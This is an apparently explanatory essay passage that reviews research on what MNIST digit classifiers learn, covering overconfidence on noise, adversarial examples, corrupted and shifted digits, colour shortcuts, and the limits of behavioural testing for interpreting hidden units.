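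Hein and colleagues got a similar effect by adding noise images to the training and rewarding the network for giving every digit equal probability on them. Average confidence on blurred noise fell from 46 to 10 percent, the lowest possible with ten digits, while test error rose from 0.51 to 0.74 percent. Another version searched near each noise image for the one that made the network most confident, and trained on that. Its test error was 0.66 percent, and uniform noise had to be scaled up by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵ before the network became nearly certain, so the theorem still applied, but only very far from any image. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra output class prevents this far-away overconfidence.

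These results support the other half of Sanderson's explanation, that training never encouraged the network to give uncertain outputs. They neither strengthen nor weaken his observation about the weight images, because the fact that a network calls noise a 5 is, by itself, little reason to conclude that it lacks edge detectors.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues first produced them in 2013, partly on networks much like Sanderson's. One had two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units and a test error of 1.64 percent. Changes averaging about 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors, and noise about five times as large caused errors on 5 percent of images.

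Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a weighted sum. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With 784 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.06, the rise is 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by 0.06 × 0.1 × √784 ≈ 0.17, or 1/28 as much.

By this calculation, units with weights spread over the whole image should be easier to disturb than edge detectors. The made-up edge detector has a sum of 10 on a stroke. Its weights' absolute values total 20, so changing each pixel by up to 0.06 can move that sum by at most 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. A unit with weights of 0.1 on all 784 pixels also reaches a sum of 10 on a stroke of 100 pixels, but the worst change moves it by 0.06 × 78.4, or about 4.7.

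Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, which reduced the error on adversarial images with ε = 0.25 from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Test error on ordinary digits averaged 0.78 percent, compared with 1.14 percent for a network of the same size trained without adversarial images. They judged by eye that the weights had become "significantly more localized and interpretable". The change in behaviour came with a visible change in the weights, but accuracy on ordinary digits was already near 99 percent and had little room to improve.

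But a fragile network may still have learned local features, because small disturbances can add up over many local units. Convolutional networks have adversarial examples too. Being able to model digits doesn't protect a network from them either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that had learned the distribution of the images, as a network must to generate new ones. Its error rate was 0.88 percent on ordinary digits and 97.5 percent on adversarial ones.

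Which mistakes a network makes can reveal more about what it has learned than how many it makes. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that trained networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier. On images that both got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same digit as the maxout network 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for a radial basis function network. This suggests that a good part of what the deep network computes resembles template matching, whatever its individual units do.

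### Shifted and corrupted digits

Sanderson expected his network to struggle with digits that are too big, too small or off-centre. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) provides a standard test of this kind, with 15 alterations that leave the digits readable. The selection below compares an ordinary convolutional network with one trained to resist adversarial examples.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
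|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.22% | 98.40% |
| Brighter | 97.32% | 44.64% |
| Random black and white pixels | 95.20% | 57.47% |
| Rotated | 93.73% | 91.51% |
| Outlines only | 67.17% | 79.76% |
| Shifted | 56.33% | 53.75% |
| Average of all 15 alterations | 91.21% | 80.06% |

The two networks' accuracy differs by less than a percentage point on unaltered digits and by more than 50 points on brighter ones. Mu and Gilmer give the likely reason. Earlier researchers had found that this kind of network resists small changes by treating every pixel above about 0.5 as white and every pixel below it as black. That works on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but brightening an image can push its background over the threshold. The corrupted images therefore expose a simple internal rule, which inspection of the network confirmed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence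 of Test Error in Noise* (2019) likewise found that an adversarially trained MNIST network handled other types of noise worse than an ordinary one did.

The shift result is harder to interpret, because edge detectors in fixed places would make a network more sensitive to shifts. Failing on shifted digits is therefore not evidence against them. If a stroke on the made-up edge detector's positive strip moves up by one pixel, it lands on five negative weights. The sum falls from 10 to −5, and the activation drops to nearly 0. The same move would barely change the activation of a unit with a wide positive blob.

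Failure on shifted digits counts against the idea that a network has learned parts it can recognise anywhere in the image. But the failure could come from a late layer, because the later layers of a convolutional network can still depend on position. The ordinary network in the table got only a little over half the shifted digits right, but it reached 99.07 percent after further training on shifted digits.

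In *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers* (2026), a feedforward network reached 96.74 percent accuracy on centred digits and a convolutional network reached 99.15 percent. The gap was much wider when the digits appeared in different places on a larger canvas. Accuracy on centred digits therefore misses much of the difference between the two designs.

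Recent networks still have these problems. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a standard convolutional network was 45.86 percent accurate on randomly rotated digits. No network could reach 100 percent on this test, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The network also classified one 3 with added noise as an 8, with 96.9 percent confidence.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more tolerance of corrupted images either. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) trained several networks on clean digits and tested them on 15 corruptions, a somewhat different set from Mu and Gilmer's, with more blur and weather effects. Each network's score is the rise in its errors on corrupted digits relative to AlexNet's rise, which is set to 100, so lower scores are better. ResNet-18, a much larger convolutional network, had 0.9 percent error on clean digits and a score of 99.9, while a feedforward network with 500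 ReLU units had 1.9 percent error and a score of 52.1.

Zhang's own method, which stores typical patterns of activation in a network with random, untrained hidden weights, had the best score, 34.1. It misclassified 11.7 percent of clean digits. The score measures only additional errors, so a method that starts with many errors has fewer correct answers that corruption can change. Still, tolerance of corruption clearly does not prove that the hidden units have learned strokes.

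*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) makes the same point for trained hidden layers. Its feedforward networks learned from images in which each pixel had up to a 75 percent chance of being replaced by noise. The networks still labeled 80 to 90 percent of clean digits correctly, even though people could hardly read the most corrupted training images. The theory predicts that as the corruption grows, such a network approaches a simple rule of comparing an image with the average image of each digit.

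### Colour instead of shape

Coloured MNIST provides the clearest evidence that a network can score well using the wrong rule. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) coloured each digit red or green and trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels at random, so a network that classified every shape correctly would match only 75 percent of them. They then chose colours that agreed with the label in 90 percent of one half of the training images and 80 percent of the other half, but in only 10 percent of the test images.

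According to *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the experiment, the network was a three-layer feedforward ReLU network with 390 units per hidden layer. Its results lie close to those of a rule that looks only at colour:

| Rule | Accuracy, training colours | Accuracy, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Trained network | 87.4% | 17.1% |

We can estimate how often the network used shape. Let p be the share of images with conflicting colour and shape on which it follows shape, and assume that it reads shapes perfectly. With reversed colours, both cues are right for 7.5 percent of images, only shape for 67.5 percent and only colour for 2.5 percent. The accuracy in percent is then

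7.5 + 67.5p + 2.5(1 − p) = 10 + 65p,

and 17.1 percent gives p ≈ 0.11. The network followed colour in about nine conflicts out of ten. On new images with the training colours, the same p would give about 84 percent. The extra points in the table probably come from memorising some of the flipped labels.

On an ordinary test set, this network would have scored well above one that reads only shapes. This is partly because the flipped labels make colour the more reliable cue, so a network that maximises accuracy on such data should use colour. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used a version without flipped labels and found that the two directions in which the images vary most still carry mainly colour. It argues that networks learn such high-variance features early in training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives a related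 explanation based on the patterns that gradient descent learns fastest.

Reversing colours remains a standard test, as in *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), but a more recent experiment shows more clearly how little accuracy can reveal. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained small convolutional networks to name one of four shapes, each usually paired with its own texture. After normal training, a network was right on 89.4 percent of images with matching textures and 5.6 percent of images with conflicting ones. A network first trained on random textures scored 87.7 and 81.2 percent. The two networks differ by less than two points on matching images, although the first relies mostly on texture and the second mostly on shape. A small vision transformer also learned to rely on texture, scoring 100 percent on matching images and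 3.8 percent on conflicting ones.

If changing only the colour in a conflict test changes the network's outputs, every hidden layer must carry information about colour. The layers may also carry this information when the outputs stay the same, because later weights can cancel its effect.

Ordinary MNIST digits have no colour, but a network could use the amount of ink as a shortcut, as it may for Casper's secret rule. Testing Sanderson's network on bold 1s and thin 0s would show whether it relies on the amount of ink.

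### How far tests can narrow the rule

A set of such tests could rule out many explanations of how a network reaches 96 percent accuracy. If thickening the strokes hardly changed the network's answers, it couldn't depend much on the amount of ink. If it failed when digits moved by three pixels, it couldn't be detecting loops regardless of their position. It could still be using whole-digit templates, or blobs or edges in fixed places, because a network using any of these would also fail when the digits moved.

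More specific images can separate some of these. One could cut a small gap in the loop of some 9s and remove the same amount of ink from the tail of others. If the gaps in the loop changed the "9" output far more, the network would be sensitive to something about loops. That sensitivity could come from one hidden unit that detects closed loops, or from ten blob-like units that each respond to a piece of the curve. To find out, one would have to hold particular units at their values for the intact 9 while showing the network the 9 with the gap, as with the 3 that turns into an 8.

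More testing doesn't remove this limit, even if it reveals the entire function. *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019) trained a copy of an MNIST network using only its answers to noise in which neighbouring pixels tended to match. The copy labelled 98.02 percent of real digits correctly, so the original's answers to noise contained a lot of information about how it classifies digits. But the copy's hidden layers are also unexplained, and they may not resemble the original's. Even where Sussmann's theorem applies, someone who recovered the weights from behaviour would still have to interpret them, starting from weight images as Sanderson did.
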